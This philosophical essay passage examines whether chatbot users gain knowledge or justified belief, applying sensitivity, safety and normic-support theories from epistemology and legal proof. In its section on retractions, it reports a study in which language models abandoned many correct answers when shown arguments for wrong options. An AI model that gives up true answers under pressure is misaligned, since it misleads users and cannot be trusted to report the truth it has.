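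Statistical evidence can also be sensitive. In Blome-Tillmann's example, Sarah is on her way to the pub to watch a match when she sees people gatecrashing the stadium and joins in. The only evidence against her is that a camera photographed her inside and that 70% of the crowd had not paid. If she had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The verdict is therefore sensitive, but the evidence seems no better than the evidence against any other spectator. Smith makes the same point by supposing that Joe took a television only because he noticed the looting and would otherwise have gone home without one.

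Enoch and Spectre reply that we have to decide what to hold fixed before we apply the test. They suggest keeping the trial and nearly everything else, and supposing only that the defendant is innocent. Sarah would then have been in the stadium with a ticket, and the court would still have found against her. This is a good reply, because a juror wants to know whether the evidence would have been different if this defendant were innocent. Learning that there would have been no trial doesn't help with that. For the same reason, when we apply the test to a chatbot's answer, we should suppose that the user still asked the question.

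Blome-Tillmann's other example is harder. Hannah is the first to climb the fence at a rodeo, and hundreds of people follow her. Without her, there would have been no crowd of gatecrashers and so no statistic against her. Enoch and Spectre think that if the court knows she led the others, the size of the crowd is direct evidence against her. If the court does not know this, they would hold the percentage of gatecrashers fixed. This gives the right answers, but the test then depends on what the court knows, when sensitivity was supposed to depend on what would have happened.

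They also stress that they never meant sensitivity to fit every case. Smoking causes cancer even though some smokers stay healthy, and sensitivity can likewise matter despite a few counterexamples. Blome-Tillmann thinks this reply is too easy, because Sarah's case seems as central as the original gatecrasher's. Courts also sometimes assign liability by market share, although such evidence is insensitive.

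Smith has a more general objection, which matters more for chatbot users. An acceptable verdict is more like a justified belief than like knowledge, and a justified belief can be insensitive, as when someone mistakes a disguised dog for a sheep. If Smith is right, a user who believed on 1 March that Hidalgo was mayor may not have known it, but the belief could still have been justified.

A defender of sensitivity could ask instead whether, on the user's evidence, the model would probably have answered differently if its answer were false. A juror with no reason to suspect a grudge can think the eyewitness would have testified differently if her testimony were false, even when she is lying, but no juror can think this about the market share. A user can think it about "Canberra", but not about an obscure birthday. This version fits justified belief better, but it departs from the original idea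 that sensitivity depends on the facts and not on what anyone thinks about them.

### Truths that could not have been false

Mathematics causes a different problem. The product 17 × 23 is 391 in every possible situation, so nobody could believe that it is 391 and be wrong. Every true mathematical belief therefore passes the test, even a guess. Becker and Black report that Sherrilyn Roush, who defends a version of sensitivity, accepts that knowledge of logical truths needs a separate account.

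Blome-Tillmann uses a similar point against the legal theory. Suppose John gatecrashed, though he might not have. The claim that he gatecrashed in the actual world could not have been false, because "the actual world" refers to this world even when we talk about other possible worlds. A court could then use the statistics to hold him liable for gatecrashing in the actual world, but not for gatecrashing. Refusing to count beliefs that pass the test trivially would avoid this absurd result, but then no expert's testimony about a mathematical truth could ever meet the standard of proof.

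The correct answer to a sum could not have been false, so it is more useful to change the question. Lopez-Paz discusses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers without error. It may still fail on four-digit numbers, probably because it has memorised a table of sums and has not learned to carry. That failure suggests that it was not working out the three-digit sums either. A user can likewise change a digit and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. This differs from a test of sensitivity because it varies the question, not whether the original answer is true.

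### What follows from a sensitive belief

If we know something, we can usually come to know what obviously follows from it, but we can believe something sensitively without sensitively believing what obviously follows from it. Suppose that a user believes on a chatbot's word that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that this belief is sensitive. If Canberra is the capital, the chatbot's answer is not a hallucination. But if the answer had been a hallucination, the user would still have believed that it was not one, so that belief is insensitive. If knowledge requires sensitivity, the user can know that Canberra is the capital but not that the chatbot was right to say so.

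Nozick knew that his theory had such consequences. Wolff (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations*, notes that on Nozick's account someone can know "p and q" without knowing q, which many philosophers regard as a refutation. Roush's solution is to count as knowledge what people correctly infer from a sensitive belief, even if the conclusion is not sensitive itself.

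That repair could make it too easy to vouch for a chatbot. A user could believe a hundred of its answers, infer each time that the chatbot was right, and conclude that it has a perfect record without checking any of them. Whether or not we accept Nozick's theory, it explains well what is wrong with this, since the user would have counted all hundred answers as correct even if some had been false. Enoch and colleagues avoid the main difficulty because they do not claim that knowledge requires sensitivity.

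### What counts as the same method?

Nozick noticed another problem, which he illustrated with a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine to spare her feelings, and she would still have believed he was well. Yet she surely knows that he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore restricted the test to beliefs formed by the same method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives his condition that someone knows a claim by a certain method only if they would not believe it by that method if it were false.

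But it is unclear what counts as one method. Nozick held that methods are the same if the believer experiences them as the same "from the inside". To a chatbot user, an answer the model looked up may seem exactly like one it produced from memory. On Nozick's view the two could count as one method, although only a search could have revealed a change of mayor. According to Becker and Black, Sanford Goldberg argues that for testimony we should identify the method more narrowly, by the speaker and how the speaker came to believe the claim. If we extend this to chatbots, searching and answering from memory are different methods, but users may not know which one they are relying on.

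Zhao, in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in the Sensitivity Subjunctives*, argues that a problem remains even after we have settled what the method is. We could ask what the person would believe if the claim were false, and count only beliefs formed by the original method. But suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so poor that she cannot tell a sick person from a healthy one. If her grandson had been ill, she would have relied on the family instead of her eyes, so her actual belief passes the test, although it is true only by luck. We could instead suppose both that the claim is false and that the person still uses the original method. The grandmother then looks at her sick grandson and thinks he is well, so her belief fails, as it should.

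The alternative also works better for chatbots. Suppose that if there were a new mayor, the user would have heard about it on the radio and never asked the model. That doesn't make an outdated model's answer any better, so we should imagine that the user asked anyway.

But Zhao thinks this version is too strict about ordinary predictions. In a case from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed, and moments later believes it has reached the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is insensitive. But most people would say he knows where the bag is. Enoch and Spectre accept that such cases may show that knowledge does not require sensitivity.

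Beliefs about who holds an office are often like Ernie's. If the mayor had resigned this morning, someone who read yesterday's newspaper would still believe she was in office. If that ruled out knowledge, nobody could know who the mayor was without checking constantly. The user of a model trained three years ago also has an insensitive belief, but the newspaper reader's is clearly better, because a mayor is far less likely to have left office in a day than in three years.

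## Could the model's answer easily have been wrong?

Ernie would have believed that his rubbish had reached the basement even if the bag had snagged in the chute. If he still knows where the bag is, that may be because the chute is so well maintained that the bag could not easily have snagged. Sosa and other philosophers therefore think that knowledge requires safety rather than sensitivity. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way.

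The user who learned from an outdated model on 1 March 2026 that Anne Hidalgo was mayor of Paris had an insensitive belief. It was probably still safe, because mayors seldom resign a few weeks before their term ends. A user who asked on 27 March, the day before Hidalgo left office, also got a true answer, but could easily have asked two days later and got the same answer when it was false. That user's belief was unsafe, like that of the passer-by who glances at the stopped clock at 8:14.

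### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses a parachute to distinguish safety from reliability. The parachute opens on 99% of jumps, but a design flaw brings it close to failing every time. Failure is improbable on any given jump, yet it could easily happen, so Pritchard thinks nobody should trust the parachute. He adds that parachutists carry a second one so that a failure could not easily happen, not because the main one is unreliable.

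The example does not cleanly separate the two ideas. A parachute that fails on one jump in a hundred is too dangerous whatever the cause, because a failure can kill the jumper. And if a second parachute fails equally often and independently, both fail on only one jump in 10,000, so carrying it also makes the equipment more reliable.

A belief that a lottery ticket has lost, based only on the odds, is almost certainly true but unsafe, because the ticket could easily have won. If the belief is based instead on a respected newspaper's report, it is safe, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers. Pritchard asks readers to imagine somebody tearing up their ticket without looking at the results, just because the odds are so long. Most people would object that this person did not know the ticket had lost.

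"Could not easily have been false" is vague. *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) quotes a more exact definition from Pritchard. On this definition, a belief is safe if it is true in most nearby possible situations where the person forms it in the same way, and in all of the very close ones.

### The argument against trusting generative AI

Pritchard accepts that generative AI, which includes language models, is usually accurate. He argues that it is untrustworthy all the same:

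1. To trust a source of information is at least to rely on it for the truth.
2. It is appropriate to rely on a source only if it could not easily be wrong.
3. Generative AI is usually right, but it is indifferent to the truth, because it imitates the answers of experts without aiming at accuracy.
4. So it could easily give a false answer.
5. So generative AI is not a trustworthy source of information.
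6. Knowledge also requires safety, so a person who believes something only because generative AI produced it does not know it.

The sixth step of Pritchard's argument applies only to chatbot users who have no other basis for their belief. He allows that users who are alert to hallucinations and ready to check answers for errors can have a safe basis, and so may gain knowledge. He also leaves open whether future systems could be trustworthy.

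The argument is about knowledge and trust, and it does not show that users' beliefs are unjustified. A false belief is never safe, but it can be justified, as when a reader believes the lottery numbers misprinted in a normally accurate newspaper. So even if Pritchard is right, a user might be entitled to believe an answer without knowing it is true.

### Does indifference make an answer unsafe?

The step from indifference to easy error is the weakest part of the argument. A thermometer has no regard for the truth, yet a good one could not easily be wrong about the temperature of a room. Other philosophers also describe chatbots as indifferent to truth. Slater, in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, recalls having argued, together with co-authors, that chatbots "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means they produce statements without regard for whether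 they are true.

Lackey's example of Stella, a creationist teacher, illustrates the same difficulty. Pritchard thinks Stella is not trustworthy as a person, because she does not believe what she teaches, but he says her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them about evolution. His second premise then implies that her lessons are safe. They are safe because her job requires her to stick to an accurate textbook. Whether a model's answers are safe likewise depends on what keeps them accurate, which may differ from one question to the next.

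Pritchard's best evidence is that models invent facts and even sources. This fits his claim that they go wrong in surprising ways, since a person who knew a subject well enough to summarize it well would not normally make up the books in the bibliography. Current assistants can often open the pages they cite, so they have a way to avoid this error, although they can still misread a page. Slater notes that reducing false output has been a high priority for AI companies. Invented sources still show that some answers are unsafe, but not that a model could easily have named the wrong capital of Australia.

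He also points out that AI can describe one image correctly and fail on another that looks identical to a human. He cites a 2019 paper by Su and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, not chatbots, and used a search program to find pixels that would cause an error if changed. The results suggest that the classifiers did not see images as people do. They are weaker evidence about safety, because nobody is likely to alter a user's holiday photo in just the way that causes an error. The markers on chest X-rays are more worrying, because an image from another hospital could easily have a different marker.

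Finally, Pritchard observes that a chatbot usually withdraws a false claim as soon as the user challenges it. He thinks a confused person or a liar would be more likely to defend the claim, so he takes the ready retraction as a sign of indifference. But models also withdraw true claims. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. They used arguments written by models instructed to defend wrong answers, and included no sign that a user disagreed.

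The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 abandoning 23.4%. When the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself, the rate rose by 7.1 percentage points on average. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

A retraction is therefore poor evidence that the original answer was false. Pritchard could say that a model that retracts true answers so readily is indifferent to the truth. But most users do not argue with a chatbot about the capital of Australia. Even if the model would have retracted "Canberra" under pressure, that does not show that its first answer could easily have been different.

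### One dishonest operator

Newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers are sometimes wrong too. If every source that makes mistakes were unsafe, people could learn almost nothing from one another.

*Safety vs. Sensitivity* (Pardo 2018) retells a case from Sosa that shows how hard it is to say which mistakes matter. A company employs a million telephone operators to answer questions about its products. One of them is a liar, and the rest are honest and reliable. The system assigns calls at random, and a caller gets an honest operator and a true answer. It would be odd to deny that the caller has learned anything. Yet, as Enoch and Spectre point out, the caller could have got the liar as easily as any other single operator.

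Chatbots can work in a similar way, since the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a one in a million chance when someone asks for Australia's capital. The draw that produces "Sydney" is as close a possibility as any other draw, just as every ticket in a lottery could easily win. If one very close error is enough to make a belief unsafe, nobody can know from this chatbot that Canberra is the capital, even though it is more accurate on the subject than most newspapers.

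We could instead require only that the belief be true in most close situations. The callers and the chatbot's users would then have safe beliefs, but so would someone who believes from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost. One of the main reasons for requiring safety was to explain what is wrong with that belief. Enoch and Spectre find the same problem in Ernie's case. It is unclear why a snagged bag should be a more distant possibility than a winning ticket, since both are improbable and neither would require the world to be very different.

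They also show that safety and probability can come apart in an awkward way. If Ernie's bag could not easily have snagged on any particular day, it seems that he could know, for each of a thousand days, that it reached the basement. He could then put these beliefs together and know that no bag ever snagged. But if each bag had a 99.9% chance of getting through, the probability that all thousand did is

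0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A user who accepts a thousand answers that are each 99.9% likely to be true is in the same position. The user should expect about one of them to be false, even though each belief may look safe.

A defender of Pritchard could reply that what matters is whether something prevents errors. Editors check the lottery numbers and somebody maintains the chute, but nothing stops a ticket from winning. Looking for such a safeguard seems a better test than counting close errors. The many texts that name Canberra keep the model from giving another answer to question A, but nothing in the training data keeps it from giving the wrong birthday in answer to question B.

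### What is the same method?

By definition, whether a belief is safe depends on what would happen if the user formed it "in the same way". Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and believes the answer. The "way" could be asking the model any question, asking it about a national capital, or typing the exact words this user typed.

If the method is asking the model any question, it often produces false beliefs, such as ones about birthdays and recent elections, so the user would not know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. But by the same standard, nobody could learn the lottery results from a newspaper whose gossip column is full of mistakes. If the method is asking the model about national capitals, it almost never produces a false belief, so the answer is safe.

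Narrowing the method to the exact words makes safety too easy. The software can be set to always choose the most likely word instead of drawing at random, and the same prompt will then normally produce the same answer. Suppose that a model set up this way guesses the product of two long numbers and happens to be right. It would give the same answer every time, and the product could not have been anything else. The user's belief therefore could not easily have been false, which makes it safe, but only because the guess was lucky.

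Gardiner and Zaharatos describe a patient whose belief has the same fault. Basil tests positive for a rare inherited disease. The test detects nearly all cases, but the disease is so rare that a patient who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having it. A doctor explains this, but Basil ignores the explanation and becomes convinced that he is ill. He does have the disease, and both his parents carry it in a form that every child of theirs would inherit. Basil could not easily have been healthy, so his belief is safe despite his bad reasoning.

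In his notes, Pardo quotes the philosopher Peter Baumann, who thinks the problem of saying what counts as one method "probably has no solution". Pardo also quotes an example from David Manley that suggests why averages can mislead. A birdwatcher is so good at recognising larks that only five other birds in the world would fool her. If all five are in her garden, next to a real lark, she does not know that the lark is a lark. Likewise, a model can be right about nearly everything and still be unsafe on the topic a user cares about if its errors cluster there.

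The belief a chatbot's answer produces is the user's, so it matters which answers the user is willing to accept. One user might believe whatever the model outputs, while another believes it about widely recorded facts but looks up birthdays and current office-holders elsewhere. Both may learn the capital of Australia from the same reply, but only the second user's policy keeps out the most likely errors. This also helps explain Pritchard's exception for users who are alert to hallucinations. Alertness helps if the user knows which kinds of question are risky. Only noticing when an answer looks odd is of little use, because an invented birthday looks normal.

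### Asking again

We can create some nearby possible situations by asking a model the same question again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which shows that each answer could easily have been different. Even if one of the dates had been right, a user who believed it would have been lucky.

Agreement is harder to interpret. If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, it could still give a different answer up to about 26% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred identical answers lower this limit to about 3%.

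Simple counting also fails when answers differ in wording but not in meaning, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a solution in *Nature* called semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = − Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the probability that belongs to the meaning c. If every answer means "Canberra", H is 0. Three equally likely dates give ln 3, or about 1.1. A high value warns that the model may be making its answer up.

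A good measure of this kind should change in response to new evidence but not to a mere rewording of the question. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested a recent method for both. Its estimates stayed practically the same in 93.8% of rewordings in one setting and all of them in another, although reordering the same information sometimes changed them. When the prompt included contradictory evidence, the estimates moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of trials.

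Models' answers can change when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several versions of each question from four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. People who checked a sample agreed that 92% to 98% of the new versions meant exactly the same as the originals. The software always chose the most likely next word, so chance played no part in the differences between answers.

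Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five percentage points, but more individual answers changed than this suggests. GPT-3.5, for example, got 80.6% of one set of mathematics problems right in their original wording and 82.1% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across all versions. But its result for the original wording differed from its most common result on 12.7% of the problems. Across all the models and tests, this disagreement affected up to about 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

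Faghih and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a question correctly. This comes closer to measuring safety than ordinary accuracy does, because a user could easily have worded the question differently. Defining the user's method as asking the exact prompt is too narrow, because a model that always gives the same answer to one wording may give a different answer to another.

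The probabilities a model gives to possible answers may help predict whether its answer would change under rewording, without the effort of rewording the question many times. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images, and measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible answers to a single prompt. When a question whose answer changed under rewording was compared with one whose answer did not, the first had the more even spread about 82% of the time. When the system declined to answer the 20% of questions with the most even spread, the error rate on the rest fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the share of answers that changed under rewording fell from 12.1% to 5.7%.

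### The stability of a model's "beliefs"

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad tried to measure stability inside the model. In their example, a model assigns the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The claim that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile than the claim that Paris is in France.

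They trained a classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. If it treats a statement P as true, they call P one of the model's beliefs. They then combined P with each other statement *x* that the model did not treat as false, in the form "Given *x*, P", and used a classifier to estimate the probability of P given *x*. The stability of P is

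γ(P) = (number of statements *x* with Pr(P | *x*) > *t*) / (number of statements *x*),

where *t* is the lowest probability of any statement that the model treats as true. A stability of 1 means that none of the other statements would push P below this threshold.

Across 12 open models, the typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of drugs. A statement's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. To see whether stability mattered for behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired statements with similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the models about them three times. In 30 of the 36 comparisons, one for each model on each subject, the model's confidence changed more on average for the less stable statements. But the differences were small, and in 24 of the 36 the margin of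 error included zero.

This resembles Pritchard's distinction between reliability and safety, since two claims can be equally probable while one is easier to dislodge. But stability concerns only how a model's states cohere with one another, whereas safety also requires the claim to be true.

### Errors that never change

All these tests can miss an answer that is consistently wrong. An outdated model might name Anne Hidalgo as mayor of Paris every time, however the question is worded, so the semantic entropy of its answers would be zero. The same could happen with the popular claim about the Great Wall of China. As Dies and colleagues note, a wrong judgement that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable without being reliable.

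The tests can therefore show that an answer is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. When someone asks again, 60 of the 100 wrong answers change, and so do 20 of the correct ones. A user who throws out every answer that changed keeps 880 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to almost 96%, but asking the model again will not reveal the remaining errors.

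### Safety in court

Pardo thinks safety matters more than sensitivity in law too. He argues that the value of legal evidence depends on how easily a finding based on it could be false, and that this explains rules about admissibility and standards of proof better than sensitivity does.

One of Pardo's examples is a defendant on trial for possessing at least 500 grams of an illegal drug. A chemist testifies that the police seized more than a kilogram. The chemist's method is sound, but it overestimates weights by up to a gram. Pardo says that if the defendant had been innocent, he would have had just under 500 grams, and the chemist would have reported more than 500. The verdict is therefore insensitive, although the evidence is clearly good.

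Enoch and Spectre reply that the nearest situation in which the defendant is innocent need not be the one where the weight is closest to the actual weight. If the drug comes in 200-gram packets, he could have had 400 grams but not 499. If the crime was worth his while only for a kilogram, he would have had none. In either case the chemist's report would have been different, so the verdict is sensitive after all. This answers the example well, but it also shows how much any such test depends on details a court may not know.

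Pardo disagrees with Enoch and Spectre about the blue bus too. He imagines ten accidents that the Red Bus Company caused. A court that relied on the Blue Bus Company's market share would get all ten wrong, while a court that relied on a 70% reliable eyewitness would get about seven right. Enoch and Spectre object that these ten cases are not typical. In ten accidents that blue buses caused, the court would make no mistakes if it relied on market share and about three if it relied on the eyewitness. They think Pardo is really applying sensitivity when he asks what would have happened if the bus had been red.

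Whether a verdict based on market share is safe also depends on facts that seem irrelevant. If the Red Bus Company has much stricter safety rules than its competitor, its buses could not easily have caused the accident, so a true verdict against the competitor is safe. If both companies drive equally badly, the same verdict is unsafe, yet the evidence seems equally suspicious in both cases. A witness who is wrong 30% of the time could easily be wrong, so a verdict based on her word is also unsafe. Safety therefore does not explain why courts accept her testimony and reject the market share. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* is also pessimistic about such explanations of legal proof, and argues that Pritchard's account and two of its rivals all fail to meet the requirements for a standard of proof.

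### Two conditions with different jobs

Gardiner and Zaharatos think it is a mistake to choose between safety and sensitivity. On their view, evidence supports a claim only if it rules out the relevant ways the claim could be false. Safety helps determine which errors are relevant, namely those that could easily have happened. Sensitivity explains what it means to rule out an error, which is that the evidence would have been different if the error had occurred.

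Their main example against relying on safety alone adapts Buchak's case of the missing phone. Only Jake and Barbara had access to a building where someone committed a violent sex crime. An investigator concludes that Jake did it, purely because men commit nearly all such crimes, and she is right. Nothing like a lottery draw decided which of them would do it, so Jake is still the culprit in every nearby situation. Her belief is safe, but she would have believed the same thing if Barbara had been guilty.

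Pritchard argues in defence that an investigator who reasoned this way in many cases could easily accuse an innocent man. Gardiner and Zaharatos reply that the investigator has only one case, and that a long series of similar ones is a remote possibility. Some critics would add that her conclusions about other men are irrelevant to whether she could easily be wrong about Jake. A defender of chatbots could likewise argue that a model's mistakes about birthdays are irrelevant to whether it could easily be wrong about Canberra.

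Gardiner and Zaharatos connect their view with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of good scientific tests, in which passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. For example, a wrestler called Ronda wants to know whether she has gained less than five pounds. Her jeans still fit, but this is poor evidence because they might still fit if she had gained more. A reading from her scales is much better. She can rule out a fault in the scales by using a second set or by weighing a dumbbell whose weight she knows, and she need not worry that the scales weigh everything correctly except her.

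The same approach helps a chatbot user decide what to check. The model could easily have made up an obscure birthday, and a birth record would show whether it had. For the mayor of Paris, the error to rule out is an answer that predates a recent change of office. The city's website would probably reveal this error, but asking the same model again would not. For Canberra, the only remaining errors may be as far-fetched as the scales that are wrong only about Ronda.

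## Would a false answer need explaining?

If Ronda's scales weighed everything correctly except her, there would have to be some explanation, such as an elaborate practical joke. A lottery ticket's win needs no such explanation, because some ticket had to win and any of them could have. Smith thinks this difference explains why courts accept eyewitnesses and reject bare statistics.

### Normal and frequent

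Smith's account rests on a relation he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if it would be less normal for the evidence to hold and the claim to be false than for both to hold. By "less normal", Smith means needing more explanation. Suppose a witness testifies that the bus was blue, but it was red. Her false testimony would need an explanation. Perhaps she lied to damage the company, or hallucinated, or another company's bus had a Blue Bus logo on it. Her testimony therefore normically supports the claim that the bus was blue. If the only evidence is that 90% of the buses are blue, and this one was red, it was simply one of the other 10%, which needs no further explanation. Similarly, Joe could just happen to be the one person who paid during the looting.

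Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*, adapts an example from Dana Nelkin that involves no accusation. A random number generator picks his laptop's background colour each time he turns it on. One of a million possible numbers makes the background red, and the rest make it blue. He turns the laptop on in a library, but before the screen lights up he walks away and sees a blue background on his friend Bruce's laptop. Smith thinks he is justified in believing that Bruce's background is blue, but only that his own is overwhelmingly likely to be. Yet he is more likely to be wrong about Bruce's, since the chance of an illusion or sudden colour blindness is surely greater than one in a million. The difference is that a mistake about Bruce's screen would mean something had gone wrong with Smith's eyes or the lighting, whereas his own background could be red with everything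 working as it should.

"Normal" here means something different from "frequent". Smith imagines Tim, who would get home by six every day if roadworks didn't keep delaying him. Even if Tim is late on most days, there is a sense in which he normally gets home by six, because something has to interfere to make him late. By contrast, a blue background on Smith's laptop is extremely frequent but no more normal than a red one.

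Smith thinks this matters to justification because it gives people an excuse. If someone believes a claim with normic support and is wrong, deceit, an illusion or some other interference is to blame, whereas someone who relies on the odds alone can be wrong without any interference. Smith's *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof* makes a similar point about doubt. A shopper needs a story, perhaps about red lighting, to doubt that a red-looking sofa is red, but needs no story to doubt that it is comfortable. Smith suggests that in a criminal trial, any doubt that needs no story is reasonable.

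### Believing a hundred claims at once

Smith makes the idea more exact by ranking possible situations from most to least normal. Evidence normically supports a claim if the claim is true in all the most normal situations in which the evidence holds. If P and Q are each true in all of those situations, then "P and Q" is too, so evidence that supports each claim also supports both together. The same holds for any number of claims, and the support for all of them together is as strong as the support for the least supported one.

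Several claims can each be very probable even though they are unlikely to all be true. Suppose a chatbot writes a report containing 100 claims, each of which is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others. As with Ernie's thousand bags of rubbish, the small risks add up, and the probability that every claim is true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So the report probably contains a mistake. But if the reader's evidence normically supports each claim, it also normically supports the claim that the whole report is correct. A claim can also be very probable without having normic support. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, but the odds normically support only the claim that one ticket will win, not the claim that any particular ticket will lose.

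In *Risky belief*, Smith (2023) accepts the strange result about the report. He defends the principle that someone who is justified in believing each of two claims is justified in believing both, and admits that it can justify beliefs that are probably false. A reader who rejects this can also require a justified belief to be probable. The reader could then believe each of the 100 claims but not all of them together, an option Smith leaves open. He also mentions a reason for requiring a high probability in court. So many things can distort an eyewitness's memory that her testimony may be fairly likely to be wrong, even though any particular error would need explaining.

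Littlejohn and Dutant raise a harder problem in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*. An eye doctor shows a patient a long series of letters and numbers, all of which look clear. The doctor then says the patient did very well and made only one mistake, without saying where. It seems that the patient can believe the doctor and still believe, of each character, that it was what it appeared to be. But these beliefs cannot all be true in any situation, normal or otherwise, so on Smith's account the patient cannot be justified in holding all of them.

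Littlejohn and Dutant think this leaves Smith with two bad options. If some of the possible mistakes are more normal than others, the patient may believe some of the letters and not others, because of differences the patient can't detect. If all the mistakes are equally normal, the patient may not believe any of the letters, only that all but one of them were right. The same reasoning would apply to a judge who learned that exactly one of the many people she convicted was innocent. She could no longer believe that any particular one of them was guilty, which would put them all in the same position as the prisoners in the yard.

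On Smith's account, a fact-checker's word could sharply change how much of the chatbot's report the reader may believe. If the reader has only the statistic that reports like this one contain one mistake on average, she may still believe the whole report. If a trustworthy fact-checker tells her that this report contains exactly one mistake, she may not believe any of it, assuming that a mistake in any one claim would be as normal as a mistake in any other. Yet each claim is still 99% likely to be true, as before. It would be sensible to look for the mistake, but giving up belief in all 100 claims seems an overreaction.

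Smith could avoid this by ignoring the fact-checker's statement when assessing any single claim, but Littlejohn and Dutant point out that he would then lose most of the logic that makes his account attractive. They prefer to explain knowledge in terms of normality and justification in terms of knowledge. On one version of this view, a belief is justified if someone in the same internal state could have known it to be true. Each of the patient's beliefs passes that test, even though one is false.

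They also argue that, on Smith's account, someone could be justified in believing "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". Suppose a person's evidence supports a claim but not the further claim that the person knows it. In Smith's logic, the evidence still supports the original claim after "I don't know this" is added to it. A chatbot user who had learned from Pritchard's argument that chatbots do not give their users knowledge might be in this position. The user could then be justified in believing both that the battle took place in 1361 and that they did not know when it took place.

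### Matches by pure chance

Smith's account is stricter than some courts about certain kinds of evidence. One example is a cold hit, where police run DNA from a crime scene through a database and find a match with someone who has no other known link to the crime. If that person is innocent, the match may have an explanation, such as a laboratory mix-up, but it may also be pure chance. On Smith's account, a cold hit therefore does not normally support guilt, and Smith accepts that nobody should be convicted on a cold hit alone. In *State v. Toomes*, a Tennessee rape case from 2005, however, an appeal court upheld a conviction based on a cold hit after hearing that the chance of a random match was between one in 5 billion and one in 185 billion.

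In *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, Di Bello argues that the problem extends to nearly all evidence of identity. Nobody has shown that fingerprints are unique, so an innocent person's prints could match the culprit's by chance. An innocent person could also happen to look so much like the culprit that a witness could not tell them apart. If the possibility of a chance match is enough to rule out DNA, it should rule out fingerprints and eyewitnesses too.

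Smith concedes the point about fingerprints. In 2004, FBI experts matched a print on a bag of explosives connected with the Madrid bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The authorities detained him for two weeks, until Spanish police found another suspect whose prints matched. But Smith defends eyewitnesses. If a woman testifies that she was having dinner with her brother when he assaulted another diner, she might be lying, or an impostor might have taken her brother's place, but she could not have mistaken a stranger for her brother by pure chance. A bystander's testimony is different if he can say only that the attacker was a slim man with shoulder-length brown hair and a thin moustache, because many people would fit that description.

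Most eyewitnesses fall somewhere in between. They recognise a stranger but cannot say exactly how. Smith thinks that their testimony still provides normic support, because there are three ways to explain false testimony:

- the witness is insincere;
- the witness's mind or surroundings have misled them;
- the witness has too little evidence for what they say.

If nothing suggests any of these, a false identification would need explaining. But if cross-examination shows that the witness relied only on a description that fits many people, a false identification would no longer be surprising, and the support disappears.

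Di Bello prefers to change the account so that a chance match counts as one possible explanation of a mistake, since "the defendant and the culprit have the same DNA profile" is more informative than "it just so happened". He would also judge normic support relative to what cross-examination has revealed so far. He considers another version, on which testimony supports a claim if the witness would owe the defendant an explanation for getting it wrong, but doubts that owing an explanation has much to do with the strength of the evidence. If it did, a chatbot's answers might never support anything, because a chatbot cannot owe anyone an explanation.

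### Is a hallucination abnormal?

In these papers Smith writes about courts, lotteries and perception, not chatbots. There are two natural ways to extend his account to chatbots, and they give opposite results.

One reading treats a false answer as bad luck in the random draw of words, like a red background on Smith's laptop. The theorem about facts seen only once seems to confirm this, since it predicts errors even when nothing malfunctions. On this reading, no chatbot's answer gives normic support to anything, because even "Canberra" could be a fluke.

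The other way is to look at where the probabilities come from. If Canberra were not the capital, we would have to explain why the many texts that name it were wrong, or why the model's answer to question A differed from theirs. On this reading, the answer justifies belief as well as an eyewitness's report does.

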